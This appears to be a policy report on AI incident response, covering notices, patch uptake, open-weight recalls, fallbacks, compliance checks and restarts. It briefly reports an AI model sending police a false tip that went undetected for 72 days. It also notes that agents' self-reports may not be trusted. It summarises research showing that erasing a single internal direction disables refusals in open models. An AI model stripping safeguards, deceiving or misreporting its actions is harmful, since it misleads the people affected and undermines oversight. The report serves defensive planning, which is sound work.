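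The four criteria would adapt well to AI. An official could ask whether the public can use the model, whether anyone is already using the jailbreak, whether an attacker could automate it, and what the model can do without human approval. An agent that makes payments would then have a shorter deadline than a tool that drafts newsletters. But the current directive covers software flaws, so it probably wouldn't apply to a model that leaves out allergies.

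CISA also has no power over most deployers. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that the agency has authority only over federal civilian bodies, though it encourages others to follow the same rules. The directive therefore binds a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a private hospital.

### Less time to patch

Inside Privacy reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which is uncovering more flaws and helping attackers use them sooner. The US national database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one criminal operation in which an AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

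Owners had no head start on attackers with the PHP2Shell flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began soon after the patch was released. The security company Hacktron found that the most advanced AI models could adapt an attack to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested failed.

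Attempts were much more common than successful break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Hacktron later described a group that had taken over 24 firewalls, but confirmed cases were still rare because an attacker had to adapt the method to each server. A jailbreak may need less adaptation, since the same text could work on every unaltered copy of a model.

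The clearinghouse that the US government ordered in June 2026 opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It is meant to speed up repairs. White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures for how many had been fixed. The results reported by August were administrative. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes software that checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to CISA's existing system. Removing duplicates could help volunteer maintainers, who might otherwise receive the same flaw from several people.

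Gold Eagle has less influence over the steps that follow. It coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

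Companies may also hesitate to send reports. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending them. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (National Law Review, 2026) noted that, as of July, the main legal protections for sharing such information ran only until 30 September. The clearinghouse could help an AI deployer if the software that runs its model has a flaw, but it has no evident role when the model itself gives dangerous answers.

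### What delay costs

Suppose that deployers patch at a steady pace, so that half of the systems still exposed receive the patch every h days. The share still exposed after t days is

E = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 30 days, 85% of systems are still exposed after a week. If h is 2 days, 9% are. Some deployers will never patch, perhaps because they have forgotten the system or never received the notice. If their share is n, the formula becomes

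E = n + (1 − n) × 2^(−t/h)

The table compares the two speeds, first with everyone patching eventually and then with 20% never patching.

| Days since the patch | Half every 30 days | Half every 2 days | Half every 30 days, 20% never | Half every 2 days, 20% never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 71% | 98% | 77% |
| 7 | 85% | 9% | 88% | 27% |
| 14 | 72% | 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 30 | 50% | Under 0.1% | 60% | 20% |

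If attacks begin one day after the patch, most systems are exposed even at the faster speed, so deployers need a restriction they can apply within the hour. A late notice increases exposure most among fast deployers. If the notice goes out two days late, the share exposed on day 7 rises from 9% to 18% when h is 2 days, and from 85% to 89% when h is 30 days.

Over a longer period, copies that are never patched account for most of the exposure. In the earlier example of 1,500 self-hosted copies, 20% are never patched and h is 2 days. Over 90 days, those 300 copies add 300 × 90 = 27,000 days of exposure. The other 1,200 are exposed for an average of about 2.9 days each, adding roughly 3,500 days. Halving h to one day would cut total exposure by about 1,700 days. Persuading deployers to patch half of the 300 as quickly as the others would cut it by about 13,100 days, so a developer should keep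 phoning deployers who have not responded, even after most of the others have patched.

The PHP data suggest that assuming a steady pace is too optimistic. IPinfo chose sites that did not show the fix on 22 October, and 12.5% of those on the cloud networks showed it a day later. If 12.5% of the remaining sites had patched each day, 82% would have patched by 4 November, but the actual figure was 22.7%. That looks more like a small group that acted at once and a large group that did nothing. Wider counts by the security company Censys show the same pattern. Cybernews reports that about 4.3 million PHP services moved to a fixed version on each of the first two days after the release, but only about 346,000 did so in the 24 hours before Monday 26 October, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

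Of the roughly 32.4 million services still vulnerable that Monday, only 8.8 million could move to a ready-made release. Most of the others ran versions that the PHP developers no longer support. The developers had published source code to repair three of these old versions, but owners had to build it in themselves. By 30 October, 29.6 million services were still vulnerable, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). These counts are rough because more than half of all PHP services hide their version, and some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. An AI developer that patches only its two newest versions should expect many deployers of older ones to keep running them.

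### Why open-weight models are harder

Anyone who scans the internet can find a PHP server, but they can't find a copy of an open-weight model on a bank's internal network, and the developer cannot recall that copy. Deleting the original file from a sharing site stops some new downloads at most. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users uploaded a copy there again. In 2025 the sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, and the news site 404 Media later found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These cases involved popular models and determined users, so a takedown might work better for a new model that few people have downloaded.

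Altered copies are difficult to match to a notice. People often compress a model to run it on cheaper machines, which changes its hash even though the fault may remain. A developer can therefore also supply a test of the model's behaviour. For the allergy fault, it could send 20 invented patient records, and any model that leaves out the allergies needs attention, whatever its name. Sending a test works less well for a jailbreak because the test would contain the attack. A trusted vendor could run that test for its customers and tell them only the result.

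People who want to misuse a model can also remove its safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal calculations, and that erasing this pattern disabled most refusals without further training. A patch can't stop people who do this, so if a public model is good at attacking water companies, officials would do better to spend the first day helping those companies protect their systems.

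### What intermediaries can do

A model-sharing site can stop downloads of the faulty version and put a warning on the model's page. It can also email account holders who downloaded the model, if it kept a record, and the owners of altered copies that name the original. Some developers already require contact details before a download. This helps them reach honest users who come to the official page, but not anyone who got the file from a friend or another site.

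A cloud provider can warn customers who chose the model from its catalogue. To reach customers who uploaded the weights themselves, it may have to email everyone who rents AI chips, which would alarm many who do not use the model.

The most useful step is to offer maintenance, so that fewer deployers have to act themselves. Suppose cloud providers and vendors maintain 300 of the 1,500 self-hosted copies and owners maintain the rest. If both groups matched the PHP figures after two weeks (96.4% patched for providers and vendors, 22.7% for owners), about 560 copies (37%) would have the patch. If providers and vendors maintained 900, about 1,000 copies (67%) would have it. The actual figures would probably be lower, because an AI patch needs more testing than a PHP update. The hospital would also have to let an outside company change its system at night.

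The companies and volunteers who make the software that loads weights and answers requests are in a position similar to Google's with Chrome. Each time their software starts, it could download a signed list of withdrawn models and check the hash of the weights against it. At first, the software would only show a warning if the model was listed. After an announced date, it would refuse to load a listed model unless an administrator confirmed that a critical service depended on the model. The university certificates suggest that this approach could work, though replacing a certificate is much easier than replacing a model.

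The check would fail on machines without an internet connection, on old versions of the software, and on any copy whose hash has changed. Much of this software is open source, so a user could also delete the check. The check would still reach deployers who had missed the notice but meant no harm. Whoever controls the list could disable thousands of services with one mistaken entry, so at least two organisations should have to sign each addition.

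### The Airbus recall

Owners can act very quickly under the right conditions. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost height, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a particular software version. It alerted airlines on Friday 28 November, and European regulators ordered them to fix the affected aircraft before carrying passengers on them again. American regulators issued a similar order.

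The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. On most of them, technicians reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By Monday 1 December, about three days after the alert, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft remained, so more than 98% were ready. The three days do not include the four weeks between the accident and the alert.

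| Condition | A320 recall | Self-hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Known owners | Aviation authorities register every aircraft, and Airbus knew the operators | The developer may have a partial list, or none for an open-weight model |
| Known versions | Airlines keep records of the software on each aircraft | Deployers compress and retrain their copies |
| A tested remedy | Most aircraft could return to an earlier, certified version | The deployer may have deleted the earlier version |
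| Trained staff | Every airline has licensed technicians or a contractor | A small deployer may have one technician |
| Enforcement | Regulators can ground an aircraft, and a flight is hard to hide | Few regulators can order a stop, and a private copy is easy to hide |
| The owner's interest | An airline loses if its aircraft crashes | A misused model may harm only other people |

Hospitals, banks and power companies could meet several of these conditions. They already have regulators, and a deployer register could record which model version each one runs and whom to contact. Their contracts could require them to keep the previous model version and have a trained person on call. With these arrangements, a developer might reach a few hundred critical deployers over a weekend. To reach anonymous holders of an open-weight model, the developer would have to rely on public warnings and on the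 makers of the software that runs their copies.

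## Keeping services running on fallback systems

A deployer that obeys a stop order still has patients, customers or callers to serve. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage. If the hospital's summary tool stops during a night shift, a doctor with 40 patients may skim their full records and miss the same allergies the faulty tool was leaving out.

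They therefore advise developers to contact safety-critical customers first, explain the fault and discuss the options for replacing the model. To do this, a developer must sort its customers before the incident, for example into individual subscribers, businesses and safety-critical users. A public notice and an email may be enough for individual subscribers.

When a customer should stop using a model depends on the problem, and a customer that is told first need not be the last to stop. If the tool is leaving out allergies, the hospital faces the greatest risk from continuing and should stop at once. If criminals are using a jailbreak from other accounts, the hospital's own use is harmless, and it could keep using the model for a few more hours while it calls in staff.

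### Four kinds of fallback

The table gives rough estimates for the hospital's summary tool. They assume that the hospital or its vendor prepared the fallback before the incident. Without preparation, just arranging a contract with a second developer could take weeks.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Loss of quality | Cost of upkeep | Could the same fault disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the model | Minutes | Usually small, but old faults return | Low, until the developer retires that version | Often, because it shares a developer, servers and much of its training |
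| Another developer's model | Minutes to hours | Hard to predict without tests | Moderate: a second contract and regular tests | Sometimes, through a shared jailbreak, cloud provider or network |
| Rule-based software | Minutes | Large, because it handles only what its rules cover | Moderate: someone must keep the rules current | Rarely, unless it relies on data that the model produced |
| Trained people | Minutes to hours, depending on the shift | Small for each record, but staff get through fewer records | High: wages and practice | No, but staff may have lost the skill |

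For the hospital, rule-based software could be a program that prints the allergies, medicines and diagnoses staff have entered in set fields of the record. It would miss an allergy that appears only in a typed letter. If the AI tool had been filling in those fields, the program would also miss any allergy the tool had left out.

Staff can replace the tool completely if there are enough of them. Suppose a doctor needs two minutes to check a summary and ten to read a full record. At 500 records a day, working without summaries takes about 67 extra hours a day, or more than eight eight-hour shifts. The hospital might manage that for a weekend by postponing planned surgery. Over 18 days, the length of the June suspension, it would need 1,200 extra hours.

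The hospital could combine these fallbacks by using the rule-based list for every patient and having doctors read the full record only before surgery. For some decisions no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of launching a nuclear weapon, and suggest that it may be safer to limit the AI's role in such decisions from the start.

### Faults that the primary and the backup share

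Ordinary breakdowns usually affect only a small part of a service. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address at which a model receives requests. Engineers ended many of them by sending requests elsewhere or adding capacity. An earlier version of the model at another endpoint would probably have kept working in most of these cases. However, the sample includes no incidents from Microsoft's two highest severity levels, where wider failures are more likely.

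Some outages affect several models at once. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that five named Claude models, and some others, returned an unusual number of errors for 78 minutes one morning. Business Today's *Claude faces outage* describes an August fault that affected both Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8. A deployer whose only backup was an older Claude model could have lost its main model and its backup together.

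A fallback model from a second developer protects against a failure at the first company, but it may make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which could distort those figures.

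*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how different a set of models is. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and that changing this baseline can drastically change the conclusion. For example, unrelated models might all choose the same wrong answer to a question because that answer is very tempting.

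Whichever side of this dispute is right, a hospital needs to know whether its backup also leaves out allergies. It can find out by running the test records from the developer's notice on the backup before switching. General results can't be used to predict this. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a backup will fail where the primary did.

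Jailbreaks are harder to check because a deployer may not have the wording of the attack. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to get past another company's filters, and officials and developers discuss whether other models on the market must also be withdrawn. A fallback from a second developer would be of little use if both models were withdrawn on the same day. The June suspension raised a milder version of this problem because the substitute, Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws as the suspended model.

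Two models can also depend on the same supplier. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). The deployer register should therefore list each fallback's cloud provider and network company as well as its developer.

### Retesting a substitute model

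Changing the model's name in the software may take a minute, but the new model may not do the same job. The vendor has to check three things it set up for the old model.

The first is the prompt, which the vendor may have spent months adjusting until the old model listed allergies at the top of every summary. With the same prompt, another model may put them at the end or use a layout that the hospital's software cannot read. It may also accept less text at once, so that a long record no longer fits, or its safety classifier may block questions about lethal doses that doctors need to ask.

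Tools need their own tests because developers use different formats for requests to outside software. A substitute model might send a date in the wrong order and book the wrong appointment. It might also act where the old model would have asked a person first.

The damage such a mistake can do depends on the substitute's permissions. A substitute should start with read-only access to records and gain more permissions only after it passes tests with invented patients. The hospital also needs an agreement with the second developer before the incident, or it could send patient records to a company with no legal right to receive them.

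A vendor can keep these checks current by sending a small share of normal work to the backup. If it sends 2% of 500 records a day, doctors can compare ten pairs of summaries daily, or 300 a month. If the backup makes a serious error in 1% of records, the chance of seeing at least one in a month is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An error that occurs once in 10,000 records would probably go unnoticed for years, so the vendor should add test records that contain the faults it is most concerned about.

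### How deployers coped in 2025 and 2026

Many deployers had an easy fallback in June 2026 because Anthropic's other models kept running. By 9:59 pm Eastern time on the day of the order, requests to the two suspended models returned errors that directed users to Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Companies that called Fable 5 from their own software had to switch to another model themselves.

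Accounts of the suspension give little idea of how much it harmed deployers. It was probably a mild test, because Fable 5 was only three days old and few services could have depended on it. Some customers had reason to stay with the substitute after Fable 5 was restored. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026) reports that subscribers could use it for at most half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and then had to pay by use, at twice the price of Opus 4.8.

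Outages affected more established services. During one on 24 February 2026, monitoring sites logged more than 4,700 reports of trouble with Claude. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley* reports a startup founder's joke that productivity there had dropped by 90%. In the August outage, a user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down* predicted that people who had left agents working overnight would find the work undone in the morning. An unattended agent needs an alarm that alerts a person when it stops.

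Researchers used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to measure how programmers' work changed when they lost access. *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* compared the daily work of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better work in the days after the ban. More experienced ones showed no consistent change, apart from small effects on routine tasks.

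That result is weak evidence about a shutdown today. ChatGPT was about four months old at the time, so programmers could return to habits they had barely given up, and *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study covered only a short period. More recently, METR (2026) found that many more developers were declining to join an experiment on AI and productivity because they did not want to work without AI. They might still be able to work without it in an emergency, though probably more slowly than in 2023.

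Oh and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards in their writing. They often underestimated how long work would take, and one worked overtime as a result. A junior developer said he couldn't "even catch a bug". Some participants also said they understood their work better when they had to reason it through themselves. With only ten participants, six of them students, the study can't show how common these reactions are. But they would be dangerous in a hospital, where staff can't put off an urgent patient and a lower standard may mean a missed allergy.

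### When a large provider stops

A deployer may have a tested backup and still find it full. Suppose three providers carry 40, 35 and 25 units of traffic, and each can take on 15% more than its own load. If the largest stops, the other two can absorb

0.15 × 35 + 0.15 × 25 = 5.25 + 3.75 = 9 units

That leaves 31 of the 40 units without a model. The shortage is smaller, but still serious, if one of the other providers stops.

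| Provider that stops | Traffic it carried | Absorbed by the others | Left without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 40 | 9 (23%) | 31 |
| Middle | 35 | 9.75 (28%) | 25.25 |
| Smallest | 25 | 11.25 (45%) | 13.75 |

The other providers would need 67% spare capacity (40 ÷ 60) to absorb everything from the largest one. No company is likely to keep that many expensive chips idle unless someone pays for them. Even ordinary growth can strain a popular provider's service. Business Standard's *Anthropic Claude outage* reports that Claude failed in March 2026 during a rush of new users, although Anthropic did not explicitly blame demand in its statement.

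The calculation assumes that the whole provider stops. If only one model is faulty, the provider can run an earlier version on the same machines, as Anthropic could in June, and lose little capacity. A deployer should try the earlier version first if it lacks the fault, to leave capacity at other providers for deployers without that option.

Providers could also run a smaller model on the 9 spare units. If it needed a quarter of the computing power for each request, it could serve 36 of the 40 displaced units, with some loss of quality. Alternatively, the two remaining providers could cap non-urgent use by their own customers. Cutting their existing load by 10% would free another 6 units.

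Retries could make the shortage worse. If deployers' software resends each of the 31 refused units three times, the providers receive up to 93 extra units. Refusing a request takes far less computing power than answering it, but enough retries can still overload a gateway. Deployers can avoid this by making their software wait longer after each refusal before retrying.

### Who should set the priority list

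Someone has to decide who gets the 9 available units. If a quarter of the displaced traffic is critical, it needs 10 units, so even a priority list limited to critical uses would leave some out unless the providers also capped other customers' usage.

The remaining providers control the machines, but they have a commercial reason to favour their biggest customers or new ones who might stay. The stopped provider may know which of its customers are hospitals, but it can't tell its competitors what to do. If the companies agreed on whom to serve, they might break competition law. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security points out that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. They also have the least power to bargain for access.

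A public body should therefore set the categories before an incident, and providers should apply them. The US Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which CISA manages, is a precedent. Hospitals, emergency services and other organisations enrol their most important lines in advance, and carriers must repair those lines first. A similar programme for AI could take its entries from the deployer register, with health regulators ranking medical uses and financial regulators ranking payments.

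The list should rank uses rather than organisations. Providers can tell a hospital's critical uses from its newsletter only if each critical use has its own account key. Deployers have an incentive to call everything critical, so the regulator could cap each deployer's priority traffic and check a sample of claims.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have a tested exit plan for outside computing services that support critical or important functions. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its work and data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The firm's contract must also include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

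A stop order could remove that transition period, because the supplier might have no legal right to continue the service for even a day. An exit plan that takes six months would not help on the first night. The same law requires firms to have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. A fallback that has to start within minutes fits better in those plans. A bank could use its continuity plan for the first days, then its exit plan if the model seemed unlikely to return.

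American health-data rules require hospitals to plan for the loss of electronic records, including how they will work in emergency mode. Their downtime procedures usually rely on paper forms and on printed or read-only copies of recent records. Staff can start these procedures quickly, but the procedures are designed for interruptions of hours or a few days, and the June suspension lasted for weeks. A hospital may also have no procedure for an AI tool that arrived in an ordinary software update. If the records still worked and only the AI summaries were unavailable, paper forms would be a poor substitute.

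British companies may already have to plan for a government stop order. An article on Mondaq argues that rules for critical sectors require resilience against foreseeable risks, and that the June suspension made such orders foreseeable. It also warns that contracts offer little protection. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. Some business-interruption insurance might pay, but money would not help an accountancy firm take on new clients while its AI system was off. The firm might cope for a few days, but a stop of several weeks could be disastrous.

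The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now in the U.S. House of Representatives, would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider rules on moving operations to a backup and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not require deployers to keep a backup, so a hospital could comply with the law and still have none ready when the provider switched the model off.

Congress could close this gap by requiring a tested fallback for each critical use and letting the regulators of hospitals, banks and power companies set the details. For small clinics, the software vendor should have this duty because it can test one backup model for hundreds of customers. Each clinic would still need someone on every shift who can work from the full record.

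## Checking that the intervention worked, lifting it, and rehearsing

Once deployers are using their fallbacks, someone has to check whether the danger has ended. A developer can truthfully say that it ordered every known customer to stop using a faulty model, even if a third of them are still running it.

### Four claims about an order

Suppose 200 companies use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers, and an update makes it pay some invoices twice. The next day at 10:00, the developer orders the companies to stop the agent. By noon it might have these results:

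| Claim | Measure | Result at noon |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sent the order | Share of affected deployers to whom it sent the order | 190 of 200 companies (95%) |
| Deployers received it | Share where someone able to stop the agent has replied | 160 (80%) |
| Deployers carried it out | Uptake, the share of affected deployers that have put the measure into effect by a given time | 140 (70%) |
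| The harm stopped | Duplicate payments leaving company accounts each hour, and money not yet recovered | 120 an hour, down from 300 |

An order counts as received only when a person who can act on it replies, because an automatic receipt from a mailbox doesn't show that anyone read the order.

The 60 companies still running the agent account for 90 of the 120 duplicate payments an hour. The other 30 come from companies that have already stopped it. Gulf News explains that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already passed to another system. If one company's agent sent 600 payments that morning, the bank may have completed 400, queued 150 and scheduled 50 for the afternoon. Staff have to ask the bank to hold the 200 unfinished payments, then search the 400 completed ones for duplicates and ask suppliers to return the money.

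The developer should also compare the number of duplicates in each hour with the number in the same hour on the day before the order. Duplicates would fall in the evening anyway, because companies approve fewer invoices then.

### Verifying that deployers complied

The host of a model can count the requests it answers. After a full stop of the faulty version, its count should be zero. If an account still gets answers, staff probably forgot to close a route. Usage data is easy to collect and covers every customer of that host, but it does not cover self-hosted copies. A customer whose requests have stopped may also have moved to a copy elsewhere with the same fault.

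Test requests can show whether the fault is still there. For the hospital's summary tool, a tester could submit invented records that contain allergies. If the fault affects one record in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, and it takes 14 tests to bring that chance below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). The tester should use the same screen as the doctors, because a request sent straight to the model could miss an old version on the vendor's backup server.

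Inspection is slower but more reliable. An inspector compares the hash of the weights on every machine with the hash of the faulty version, and reads the logs to see when each copy last ran. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow such inspections, but only of large operators.

The best evidence that an intervention on an agent worked usually comes from the systems the agent acts on. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder advises companies to treat an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim and to keep independent logs that the agent can't alter. For the payment agent, that means relying on the bank's statement rather than the agent's report that it has stopped.

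### What a sample of 300 deployers can show

Inspectors can't visit thousands of deployers during an incident, but they can check a random sample. If a share f of deployers has failed to carry out the order, the chance that a sample of n contains no failures is

(1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower if more deployers are failing. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, so 60 clean checks support a rate below 5%. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

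The result applies only to the list from which inspectors drew the sample. In the earlier example, the plan reached 8,300 of 10,000 deployments. Suppose the register lists only those 8,300. A 1% failure rate on the list would mean 83 failures. The 1,700 unlisted deployments could not be selected and probably never received the order. If all of them are still running the faulty model, the true failure rate across the 10,000 is nearly 18%, and a larger sample from the same list would not reveal it.

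A random sample can also include too few of the deployers that matter most. Only 300 of the 8,300 deployers are self-hosted, so a random sample of 300 would include about 11 of them. Even if all 11 passed, the failure rate among self-hosted deployers could still be nearly a quarter. Inspectors should sample each route separately and check every critical deployer if they can.

Some deployers will not answer, and leaving them out can make the order look more effective than it was. If 30 of the 300 don't respond and inspectors exclude them, the 270 clean checks support a failure rate of about 1.1% or less. But those 30 deployers may be the ones that never received the order, so inspectors should count them as failures until someone has checked. Inspectors should also draw another sample the next day, because a deployer that stopped at noon may switch the model back on when work piles up.

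### The American incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents, in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices mainly concern training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of agents that developers have not yet released and that run with reduced safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. A hospital or a payments company would have to adapt the document, but the parts on evidence, recovery and reporting need little change.

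The agencies ask organisations to preserve what investigators will need, including the model's weights, the environment it ran in, and the actions that controls rejected. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant, and National Law Review adds that people should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family than the one involved. Developers can easily destroy evidence by accident. If a developer overwrites the faulty payment agent during a hurried rollback, it may never learn why the agent paid twice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* points out that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, so running the agent again may not help.

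Preserving evidence can conflict with privacy rules. A hospital's logs contain patient records, which the hospital may have to delete on a schedule. National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident.

For recovery, the agencies want organisations to rebuild from copies they have verified, confirm that monitoring and shutdown controls work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's original actions. Organisations should then document their decision to resume and the risk they have accepted. If the incident happened during training, recovery should neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

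Organisations are asked to notify compromised parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through on the way to another target. They should also meet their legal reporting duties, voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses. He also cites a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. His company sells security services, but his objection is sound for the payment agent, because a stolen or forgotten access token could let payments continue after every monitored machine had stopped showing activity.

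National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If that happens, they could influence contracts and lawsuits without becoming law.

### British advice on stopping agents

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice for organisations that deploy AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice recommends human oversight, tight access controls, and sandboxing, which confines an agent to an environment that limits what it can reach. The advice is interim, and the NCSC is working with partners on formal guidance, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

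Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's own program may not be enough. Gulf News explains that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop were similarly concerned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services.

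The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell easily whose agent they are dealing with. This would help when the owner hasn't noticed a fault. For example, a supplier that receives the same payment twice could phone the company whose agent sent it.

The British government has said that serious incidents with AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than existing emergency arrangements can handle. According to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC and the government's AI Security Institute are helping to develop a response, and ministers will look at how organisations should report near-misses.

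### Deciding to restart

One person should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should take more than one. A mistaken restart brings the danger back after deployers have relaxed, which is worse than losing a few hours of work to an unnecessary stop. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that favours stopping. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

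The American agencies recommend that training, testing or deployment resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. Senior leaders are also accountable for lost revenue, so their approval alone is weak protection. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, Xiyue (2026) argues that the laboratory shouldn't certify its own account as final, because it has commercial and reputational reasons to settle quickly on an explanation. Under this proposal, which Xiyue describes as early-stage, independent experts would assess the evidence and accountable officials would decide what risk society should bear.

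That division could work at a smaller scale too. The developer's engineers would sign that the repair passed its tests, an outside tester would sign that it had repeated them, and a named executive would accept the remaining risk. Any official who ordered the stop would also have to agree to lift it. Each deployer would still decide when to return, since a model that is safe enough to help with a newsletter may still be too risky for surgery. The parties should choose the signatories and tests before an incident, to avoid a delay like the 18 days of negotiation over Fable 5.

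For the payment agent, the signatories could require all of these results:

- The repaired agent pays each invoice once when testers replay the invoices it paid twice.
- It also handles new invoices correctly, including two genuine bills for the same amount.
- Staff have cancelled or settled every payment left over from the incident.
- Staff have replaced the agent's passwords and access tokens, and the old ones no longer work.
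- The stop switch works on the new version.

Restarting the agent could itself cause duplicate payments. If staff paid 80 invoices by hand while the agent was off, and it resumes with an old list of unpaid invoices, it will pay all 80 again. Staff must update the agent's records before restarting it. The company could then let the agent prepare payments for a person to approve, and restore its ability to send money a few days later.

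No set of tests removes all risk, so the executive who signs should see a numerical estimate of the risk that remains. Suppose the repaired summary tool finds the allergy in all 300 test records. The arithmetic used earlier for a sample of deployers supports a miss rate below 1%. If the hospital summarises 100 records with allergies a day, the tool could still miss almost one a day. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test records with no misses. The hospital might accept the remaining risk for routine appointments and keep doctors reading the full record before surgery.

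Deployers should receive the restart notice through the same signed channel as the stop order. The notice should identify the repaired version and its hash, describe the remaining risk, list the tests each deployer should run and the restrictions that still apply, and name who approved the restart.

The public needs less detail. Xiyue suggests telling people whether access has been paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, and sharing details that could help someone repeat an attack only with those who need them.

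### Exercises held so far

CISA's first exercise on AI incidents brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that the scenario was a cyber incident serious enough to disrupt an AI system and require someone to intervene. The exercise aimed to find ways to share information, assess participants' response procedures and identify improvements. Those aims are sensible for a first exercise, but a delivery plan also needs results measured in minutes and percentages.

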